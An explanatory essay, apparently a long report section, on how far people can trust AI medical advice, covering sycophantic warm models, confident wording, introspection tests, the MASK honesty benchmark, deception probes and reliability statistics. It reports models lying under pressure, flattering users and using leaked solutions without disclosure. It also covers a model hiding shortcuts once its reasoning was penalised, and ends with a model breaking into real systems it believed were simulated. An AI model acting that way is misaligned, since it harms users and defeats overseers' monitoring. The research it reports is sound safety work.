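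Judging each answer separately is fairly sensible in the case of the uncle and the laptop, since most adults can tell whether an argument about a broken promise has any merit. It would be much riskier for the elderly man, who cannot tell by reading whether six hours between doses is safe. For him, the assistant's record is better evidence than how reasonable its answer sounds. These experiments show that a poor opinion of an adviser may do little to stop people from believing its next plausible answer, but they do not establish that people would ignore a bad record when asking about medicines.

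### Warmer answers and more mistakes

The Oxford experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that making a machine seem kinder can also make it less accurate. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

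The researchers gave the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 points on a test of common falsehoods, 5.4 points on conspiracy theories and 4.9 points on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, a substantial increase given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The gap widened when the user seemed vulnerable. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user said they felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed. A warm model might likewise agree with a man who says he is miserable and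 thinks he should double tonight's dose.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but this explained very little of the difference in error rates. When the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, error rates changed little or fell. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect, though it raised one model's error rate by as much as 14 percentage points when users stated false beliefs.

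Researchers do not yet know why warmth has this effect. One possibility is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns to sound kind from their writing also learns to soften the truth. Another is that the people who judge models during training reward warm answers even when those answers are wrong.

All five models in the experiment date from 2024, and companies may use more careful methods to give their products a personality. But the problem has also appeared in a commercial product. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them.

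Ibrahim and colleagues measured how warm the models seemed and how often they were wrong, but not how much users trusted them. According to Everett and colleagues, people's trust in healthcare chatbots depends partly on how authentic the chatbots seem. A preprint also found that people see sycophantic AI as more intelligent and more moral. If these findings are right, the training that makes a model wrong more often could also make people trust it more.

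The two effects could combine. Suppose an assistant gets 20 in every 100 questions wrong, and its user checks half of its answers with a pharmacist. He then acts on about 10 wrong answers. After an update, the assistant sounds kinder and gets 27 wrong, a rise close to the average in the experiment. Because he likes it better, he checks only 30% of its answers. He now acts on about 19 wrong answers, almost twice as many as before, although the error rate has risen by only about a third.

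### Confident wording

A language model often has information about its uncertainty that its words do not convey. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the probability of the option it chooses can serve as a measure of its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this probability with readers' confidence in the same answers.

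In one study, 301 people in the United States were each given 40 questions, with an answer and explanation for each from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. In comparisons of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models had assigned more confidence to the correct one about 75 to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' usual explanations did so only 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

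On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a mixture of high and low model confidence, so they included many hard questions, and the two models got only 50 to 55% of them right. People who were used to better answers would have expected too much. But that would not explain why participants were so poor at spotting which answers were wrong.

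In a second experiment, each explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its actual confidence. Readers adjusted their own confidence to match. They also had more confidence in longer explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some participants saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations they ranked the correct answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw no explanation.

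A developer could therefore make users more confident in an assistant by making its answers longer, without making them any more accurate. The warm models had a slight disadvantage here, since their answers averaged 734 characters and the original models' averaged 877. Their warmth might then raise a user's trust while their shorter answers lowered it, and neither effect would depend on accuracy.

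The models in this experiment are several generations old, and newer ones may express doubt more often. The findings about readers are more likely to still hold, because people will probably keep taking a long, fluent explanation as a sign of knowledge.

### The same sympathy under two labels

Users also care about where kind words come from. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply generated by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it.

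People who believed that a person had replied rated the response as more empathic and supportive. They also felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The pattern held across reply lengths, delays and language models. Participants found a reply less supportive if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI, even though nobody had suggested this. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could have answered at once.

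Rubin and colleagues distinguish three parts of empathy: understanding someone's situation, sharing their feelings and caring about them. The difference between the labels came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing and caring. This makes sense if people think a machine can work out why they are upset but cannot share the feeling. It also supports Kirton's idea that people want to matter to those they trust, since participants gained something from believing that a person had made an effort for them.

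In the studies by Landes and colleagues, people followed advice labelled as coming from an AI as readily as human advice, but sympathy labelled that way comforted people less. Telling the elderly man that he is talking to a machine might therefore make its sympathy less comforting without making him more careful about its advice. This is a conjecture, because the experiments involved different people and different tasks, but researchers could test it by giving the same users both comfort and advice.

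There are still good reasons to tell him that a machine wrote the reply. He may value a kind reply more if he thinks a person wrote it, but he would be valuing attention that nobody gave him. If he found out later, he would have a fair complaint against the company, even if the reply had been helpful.

### Stating uncertainty

The most direct remedy for overconfident wording is to match the wording to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of doing this using data from their second experiment. They set two confidence thresholds and kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to fit: "not sure" below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" between the two and "sure" above the upper one. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

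However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, so learning that its answer was doubtful didn't tell them which answer was right. Similarly, knowing that the assistant is unsure helps the man much more at noon, when he can ring a pharmacist, than at midnight, when he is alone with the assistant.

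Suppose an assistant answers 100 of a user's questions about medicines and gets 90 right. It expresses doubt about 20 of its answers, of which 8 are wrong and 12 are right. If the user calls a pharmacist about all 20, he catches 8 of the 10 mistakes but makes 12 unnecessary calls. If he has nobody to ask and ignores all 20, he avoids the 8 mistakes but also loses 12 correct answers. If a cautious company makes the assistant express doubt about everything, he can no longer tell which answers to check.

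Attempts to reduce people's overconfidence can also make them less confident when they are right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether statements were true, with help from either retrieved passages or a model's explanations. Those who saw retrieved passages were too confident when they were wrong. Explanations, including ones that set out opposing arguments, lowered people's confidence in their wrong judgements, which would look like a success on its own, but they also lowered confidence in correct ones.

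### Leaving out claims to feel

Designers could also stop an assistant from saying that it cares, worries or is sorry, but the evidence for this remedy is less direct. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold made consistently fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. But the cold style was also more concise and direct, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a model stopped claiming to have feelings but otherwise kept its style.

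The empathy studies give a separate reason to drop them. Expressions of shared feeling and care lose much of their value when people know they come from a machine. An openly artificial assistant might therefore lose little by dropping "I'm worried about you" and keeping a sentence that shows understanding, such as "Missing a dose can be worrying, especially when you're on your own". This would also avoid a claim that nobody can verify. But the man might still call the assistant "he" and feel that it likes him, because the ELIZA effect does not depend on the program claiming to have feelings.

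Some users would lose comfort if an assistant stopped expressing feelings. A lonely person may know that it is a machine and still like to hear that it missed them. A flat manner could also make good advice less convincing. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports a study in which people's trust depended on how well an AI's style suited the severity of the situation, and not simply on whether it seemed friendly or logical. For example, a brisk reply might suit someone who has just taken the wrong tablets better than a chatty one, but could put off the same person when they ask about a vitamin pill.

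Ibrahim and colleagues suggest keeping the warmth and training against its side effects. Developers could reward models for warmth and accuracy together, or train them on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. It is not yet known whether either method would work. Developers can at least repeat their accuracy tests after every change to a model's personality and include questions from users who are sad or mistaken, because the warm models' scores on standard tests gave little sign of the problem.

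### Prompting people to think first

Another remedy is to make users think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In some versions, people had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear or ask for it. They followed bad suggestions less often in these versions than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

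So a company that competes for customers has a reason to leave the obstacles out. The people who most need the obstacles may also benefit least from them. The man might find a forced pause irritating when he is tired, and stop asking the assistant about his tablets altogether.

Thinking harder also helps only if users have the knowledge or information to judge the model's answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases, so overruling it made the results slightly worse. A prompt that only asked "Are you sure?" could encourage users to overrule the model more often.

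Prompts might also make people too quick to abandon a good system. Everett and colleagues note that trust in an algorithm falls quickly once people see it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. If a prompt led the man to notice that the assistant had the date wrong, he might stop listening to its warnings about dangerous combinations of tablets, even though those warnings could be much more accurate than his own memory.

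A better prompt would ask for something he can check. Before telling him to take a late dose of his blood thinner, the assistant could ask him to read out the name and strength on the box and say when he last took one. His answers might expose a mistake that neither he nor the assistant would have found by reconsidering the advice. The assistant could ask these questions only about medicines where an error would be dangerous, and skip them for his vitamin pill.

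## What self-reports and internal measurements can show

Instead of reading out the label on the box, the man could question the assistant. Suppose he asks whether it is telling him the truth about his blood thinner, and it replies, "I am being honest with you." This should reassure him only if the assistant is more likely to produce the sentence when its advice is honest than when it is misleading. In terms of odds,

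odds of honesty after the reply = odds before × P(reply if honest) / P(reply if misleading)

If the machine would give this reply to 95% of the users it was answering honestly and 90% of those it was misleading, the reply should raise the man's confidence that it is being honest with him only from 90% to about 90.5%. The odds would rise from 9:1 to 9.5:1.

The probabilities are likely this close because the model learned its phrases from liars as well as honest people, and because training can reward a reassuring sentence whether or not it is true. ChatGPT, for example, falsely reassured Amanda Guinzburg about her essays.

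### Whether people discount AI testimony unfairly

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that people apply such doubts selectively. If a chatbot gives 1066 as the date of the Battle of Hastings, we check the claim, dispute it or accept it, much as we would if a person had made it. But if the same chatbot says it finds a problem interesting, we dismiss this as "just saying that". The usual justification, that the model learned to talk about feelings from human writing, also applies to what it says about 1066. People also tend to believe a chatbot when it denies having feelings and explain away its claims to have them, although training shapes both. The paper argues that we should evaluate what chatbots say about themselves before rejecting it, but does not argue that they feel anything.

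Once developers have trained a model to claim feelings, deny them or express uncertainty about them, what it says about its feelings is suspect. Petruzella calls this the "credibility trap". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. It reports that in interviews about its circumstances, the concern Mythos 5.1 raised most often was whether its self-reports were valid, since it might answer positively only because of its training. Training could also have produced that remark, however frank it sounds.

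The best reply to the charge of inconsistency, which Petruzella discusses at length, is that a chatbot's testimony about history and its testimony about its own feelings have different sources. Historians studied evidence about Hastings and the model learned from what they wrote, so its answer is based indirectly on evidence of the battle. Human writing about feelings gives the model a vocabulary, but no information about its own states. We also cannot look up what a chatbot feels, as we can the date of a battle.

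Petruzella answers that people's reports of their own feelings have no such outside source either. We accept them because we assume people have access to their own minds, and the dispute is about whether a model has similar access. A critic can add that other people share our biology. Petruzella grants that this matters, but notes that we are less confident about consciousness in insects than in mammals, although both are biological. We must therefore be relying on more specific features, such as the complexity of the brain, and critics should say which features a machine would need.

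That demand is reasonable, but until someone meets it, the difference in sources justifies giving little weight to the assistant's "I care about you", though not giving more weight to "I have no feelings". Petruzella mentions people with depersonalisation disorder, who may sincerely report that they have no real inner life even though they plainly still have experiences.

### Planting a thought in a model

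One way to test a self-report is to create the internal state that the model should report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an experiment of this kind, which Anthropic first reported in 2025. It involves a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes text. Lindsey asked Claude to talk about a word, such as "bread", recorded the activations and subtracted their average for other words. The result, v, represents the concept of bread. He then added it to the activations at one layer while the model was answering a different question:

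h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations and α for the strength of the injection. The model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one, though with that many trials the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%. Injecting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then added that the ocean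 remained calm.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on sincerity, because it concerns whether a model meant what it said. He inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had intended it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it said the word was intentional, even though it had not chosen it. The model's answer therefore depended on its internal states as well as on the text of the conversation.

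Other researchers have since repeated the first experiment on models that outsiders can inspect. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suspected that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would suppress correct reports. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

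If half of the trials in this test contained an injection, the unaltered trained model's "no" would be right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, because it would wrongly deny 89 injections for every 100 correct denials. This supports Petruzella's point about denials. After the alteration, the model's "yes" would be right about 90% of the time.

Models notice an injected concept more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two larger models with 821 concepts. One of them, Qwen3-235B, detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Injections also led Qwen to make plainly false claims.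 In 29% of trials at one of the layers where it did well, it reported feeling as though it had hands.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting injections specifically. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had done well on the original test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still could not tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. A simple alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity rose above some level might do as well without any self-knowledge. Claude might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not test it because outsiders have no access to its activations.

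An alarm for unusual states could be useful in the medicine assistant, but "I am being honest with you" is a more specific claim. It implies that the advice matches what the assistant takes to be true. Researchers can test this without asking the assistant about itself.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

The best-known test of this kind is MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. They treat a model's answer as its belief if it gives that answer consistently when nobody is pushing it to lie. Applied to the medicine assistant, the test might go as follows:

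1. Ask three times, neutrally, whether taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.
2. Ask two related questions to check that the answers fit together. If they do not, record that the model has no clear belief.
3. In a separate conversation, apply pressure. For example, tell the model that it works for a company that makes ibuprofen and must reassure worried customers.
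4. Have another model extract the claim from each answer, and compare them. A contradiction counts as a lie and a match as honesty. If the model avoided making a clear claim under pressure, record an evasion.

The MASK benchmark has 1,500 scenarios with pressure prompts written by people. A model that believes something false can still pass, so MASK separates honesty from accuracy. When Ren and colleagues compared 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but scored lower on honesty. In an online post also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers said they were confident only that honesty did not improve.

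In 2025, xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Some later models have done much better. The online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports honesty scores of 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard accompanying Scale Labs' *MASK* uses a private set of scenarios, and its scores range from 42.4% to 96.3%.

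But newer models are not always more honest. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, it was more willing to write things it did not believe when instructed to, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false but judged that the text would do little harm. Readers may disagree about whether writing a hoax on request is lying, but it would be much more worrying if the assistant applied the same reasoning to a false reassurance about tablets.

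The scores also look better than they should, because the honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasions and cases without a clear belief, which Scale Labs puts at about 25 to 35% of responses, therefore count in the model's favour. A model that scored 96% with 30% of its responses in these categories would have stated its belief in only 66% of cases, and a machine with no beliefs would score 100%. *smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the benchmark's creators should also have published the share of honest answers.

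The automatic marking makes mistakes too. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time, so differences of a few points between models may mean little. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier answer was honest. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. This suggests the benchmark measures something real, but it isn't evidence of introspection, because the model could have identified the false answers by rereading them.

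Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, objects more generally to testing such properties through behaviour. On this view, an agent has them only if it acts intentionally, understands the norms that apply to it and bears the consequences of its actions, and current AI systems meet none of these conditions. If so, MASK does not measure honesty in the full sense. The man's daughter can still learn from it that an assistant will contradict its own best answer when someone gives it a reason to.

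MASK also doesn't measure lies of omission. The assistant could truthfully tell the man that ibuprofen is a common painkiller, leave out that it is dangerous with his blood thinner, and still pass. Anthropic tested for a different kind of omission by giving models programming tasks whose solutions were already in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

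### Looking for deception in the activations

A second method looks for signs of deception inside the model. Researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers and record the model's activations as it produces them. They then fit a simple classifier, often called a probe, which gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is again the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the answer is deceptive. The researchers choose a threshold for p above which the classifier flags the answer, and test the classifier on situations that were not in its training data.

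In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect deception from the internal activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. The tests included more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the classifier caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

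False alarms are a serious problem when deception is rare. Suppose the medicine assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are deceptive. A classifier with these error rates would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 100 honest answers, so more than nine in ten flagged answers would be honest. The company could reasonably ask a pharmacist to review all 110 or so, but it should not tell the man that his assistant lied just because an answer was flagged.

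The classifier may also have learned to detect the wrong thing. If the model produced every deceptive training example under an instruction to lie, the classifier might detect the instruction and miss a model that deceives without one. Singh and colleagues found a similar flaw in earlier research that had models predict labels derived from their own internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input words predicted those labels about as well as the models did. Anyone who builds a deception detector could run the same check. If a classifier given only the words does as well as the detector, the detector's success is no evidence that it has found anything like an intention to deceive.

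Even a perfect deception detector would miss honest mistakes, such as when the assistant recommends the wrong dose but internally represents it as the right one.

Anthropic also trained a system, called a natural language autoencoder, that describes a model's activations in words. An AI investigator used these descriptions to look for places where an early version of Mythos 5.1 seemed to represent something it had not written. In some cases the model appeared to treat a caveat as important but left it out of its response, a kind of omission that MASK misses. The descriptions are themselves generated text and can be wrong. The investigator mostly examined conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, so the findings do not show how common such omissions are.

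### Reasoning that only looks candid

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may be no more honest than the answer itself. For example, in October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which the company had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

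Someone who read only the reasoning could have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a similar result at OpenAI. When researchers deliberately penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. The paper advises developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

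Developers could spoil a deception classifier in a similar way. If they trained a model until the classifier stopped flagging it, the model might learn to deceive without producing the activity that the classifier detects.

Models may also be able to control what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at doing this, and took the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The contradiction in the moon-landing case was exposed because Mythos 5.1 admitted in its reasoning that the story was false. Without that admission, there could still have been a contradiction.

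### Why these tests do not reach feeling

MASK and deception classifiers work best for assertions. If the assistant tells the man that he can safely take a late tablet, researchers can ask it the same question in a neutral setting and compare the answers. They cannot test "I'm sorry I missed this morning" this way, because asking "Do you regret it?" neutrally only produces another self-report, with the same doubts about its origin.

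Researchers would face a similar difficulty in training a classifier to recognise felt regret. They would need examples of apologies the model made with regret and others it made without, and nobody knows how to label them. They could instead look for a functional state that appears when the assistant finds an error and makes it check later doses more carefully. Finding one would be useful evidence about the assistant's future behaviour, but not about whether it felt regret.

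These methods therefore test whether a model's statements are consistent with what it represents as true. A machine could pass them all without feeling anything, or fail because real concern for the man led it to tell him a comforting lie.

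## Judging reliability from behaviour

An assistant that says what it represents as true can still recommend the wrong dose. To decide how far to rely on it, the man needs to know how often its advice is right. Dorsch and Deroy wanted companies to communicate this instead of trustworthiness, but a company first has to measure it.

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, cites an engineering definition of reliability that specifies the task, the conditions and the length of time. By this definition, a company that calls its assistant "99% reliable" has not said enough, because the figure could cover reminders or advice about missed doses, clear or slurred speech, one answer or a year of answers. If the man asks one question a day, and each answer independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of a year without an error is 0.999^365, or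 about 69%.

### When a success rate is high enough

Gambetta's definition of trust led to a break-even rule for following advice. If right advice would benefit the man by B, wrong advice would cost him L, and ignoring the advice would gain and cost him nothing, he should follow it only when its chance p of being right satisfies

p > L/(B + L)

Suppose that good advice about a late tablet is worth 1 to him, because it spares him the effects of a missed dose, and that bad advice would do 50 times as much harm. With B = 1 and L = 50, p must exceed 50/51, or about 98.04%, so he can accept an error rate of up to about 1.96%.

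He usually loses something by ignoring the advice, however, and he often has a better option. At noon he could ring a pharmacist. If the pharmacist is always right, ringing gains him B − c, where c is the time and trouble of the call. The assistant is then the better choice only if its error rate is below c/(B + L). If c is 0.2, the limit is 0.2/51, or about 0.4%. At midnight he may have nobody to ask, and he might lose 10 by doing nothing. Following the assistant is then better than doing nothing if p exceeds 40/51, or about 78%. So an assistant that he should not rely on at noon may be worth following at midnight.

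### How many error-free cases are enough

Imagine that pharmacists check the assistant's answers to n independent questions about missed doses and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is e, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

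(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small e, ln(1 − e) is about −e. So if there are no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 cases. For the medicine assistant, the rule gives a requirement of 3/0.0196, or about 153 error-free cases, compared with 152 from the exact formula.

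Even a good assistant could easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the man's limit, would get through 153 cases without an error only about 46% of the time. A company can allow for one error by planning a longer test of about 240 cases. But it must choose the length beforehand and should not keep testing new versions until one passes. If it tried 20 versions that each had an error rate of 2%, slightly too high, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one passed by luck.

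The 95% bound is also more cautious than the break-even rule requires, because that rule uses the expected error rate, not the worst plausible one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire when people use these bounds in later decisions. If someone starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 1.96% after 50 cases. Under another standard assumption of ignorance, 25 cases are enough. The paper recommends using whatever else is known about the risk, because different assumptions of ignorance can give conflicting advice. For a company selling dosing advice to people who cannot check it, 153 cases is still a sensible minimum.

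### Calibration

A single success rate doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. If the assistant also states how confident it is in each answer, the man can rely on some answers and check others, as long as its confidence matches how often it is right. This match is called calibration. In the following invented results, pharmacists have checked 700 answers about missed doses.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Actual success rate |
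|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| 90% | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 70% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The assistant is well calibrated in the first row and overconfident in the other two. It is right on 89% of all 700 answers, but the man needs 98%, so without the confidence figures he should not follow any of the answers. With the figures, he might follow those in the first row and ring a pharmacist about the rest.

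Even the first group does not quite meet the stricter standard. Its observed error rate is 1%, but with four errors in 400 answers the 95% upper bound is about 2.3%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared ways to choose a confidence cut-off above which a system makes decisions by itself, with the aim of keeping its error rate below a promised limit. When the cut-off was based on the observed error rate alone, with no allowance for this margin, the system exceeded the limit in 147 of 190 evaluations. With a more cautious rule, it exceeded the limit much less often but made 51 to 165 fewer decisions per 1,000 by itself.

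Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful confidence figures. An assistant that said it was 89% sure of every answer in the table would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the man couldn't use that figure to tell which answers to check.

Training can make calibration worse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that rewarding a model only for right answers often does this, because it does not penalise guessing. They added a penalty based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is p, its average penalty is

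p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated probability, q, equals the real probability, p, so exaggerating confidence increases it. If the real chance is 70%, a model that says 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that says 100% has an average penalty of 0.30. Training with this penalty improved accuracy and calibration.

The tests that developers use to compare models can also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is the break-even rule again. For the man's threshold of 50/51, a mistake would lose 50 points and a right answer would earn 1.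 Developers could then check whether a model declines to answer when it should, even if it never states a percentage. But every mistake on a question loses the same number of points, so the scheme would not distinguish a slightly late tablet from a fatal overdose.

### Where a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the test questions are a random sample of those the assistant will be asked in use. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models and reached an error-free result in all 604 test cases. This puts the upper bound on its failure rate near 0.5%, but the paper applies the bound only to the mixture of cases tested, not to any description a user might write.

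The medicine assistant's test questions might all come from pharmacists who type drug names correctly, while the man asks about "the little white one". Rewording one question 153 times would not produce 153 independent cases either. The bound can also be much weaker for the medicines that matter most. If only 30 of the 153 questions concerned blood thinners, the error rate for those could still be as high as about 10%.

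A clean record is also weaker evidence if errors go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a treatment is reported to have caused no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If the pharmacists who check the assistant notice only half of its mistakes, 153 apparently clean cases put the upper bound on its error rate at about 4%, not 2%. The man's own experience is even weaker evidence. Many wrong answers do no visible harm, so 153 uneventful days do not show that every answer he received was right.

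Counting mistakes works least well when the mistakes are rare but disastrous. If one kind of mistake would be 100,000 times as bad as a right answer is good, its rate must stay below about 1 in 100,000 for the benefits to outweigh the harm. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 cases without such a mistake. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on up to a million variations of school mathematics problems. On one type of problem, a Qwen model failed 0.0614% of the time and one of OpenAI's open models 0.0254%, a difference too small for an ordinary test to detect. A computer can mark that many mathematics answers, but pharmacists would have to mark answers about tablets, and no company will pay them to mark a million.

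Physical systems can have even harder targets. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, including an architect of driver-assistance systems who aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. To show this by counting failures alone, a single car would have to drive without failure for 300 million hours, or more than 34,000 years.

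Designers therefore need other evidence. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe an approach called computational reliabilism, in which people judge an AI system by indicators such as its technical robustness and how well it fits established scientific practice with computers, even though they may never understand how it reaches its results. Designers can also limit what the system can do, which Bosch and colleagues call containment. For example, a simple program could stop the assistant from recommending more than the prescribed dose. The man's protection from an overdose would then depend mainly on code that engineers can check line by line.

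### Acting on a false belief

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, so a clean record in testing can overstate how well they will behave in use. They may also behave badly because they mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated.

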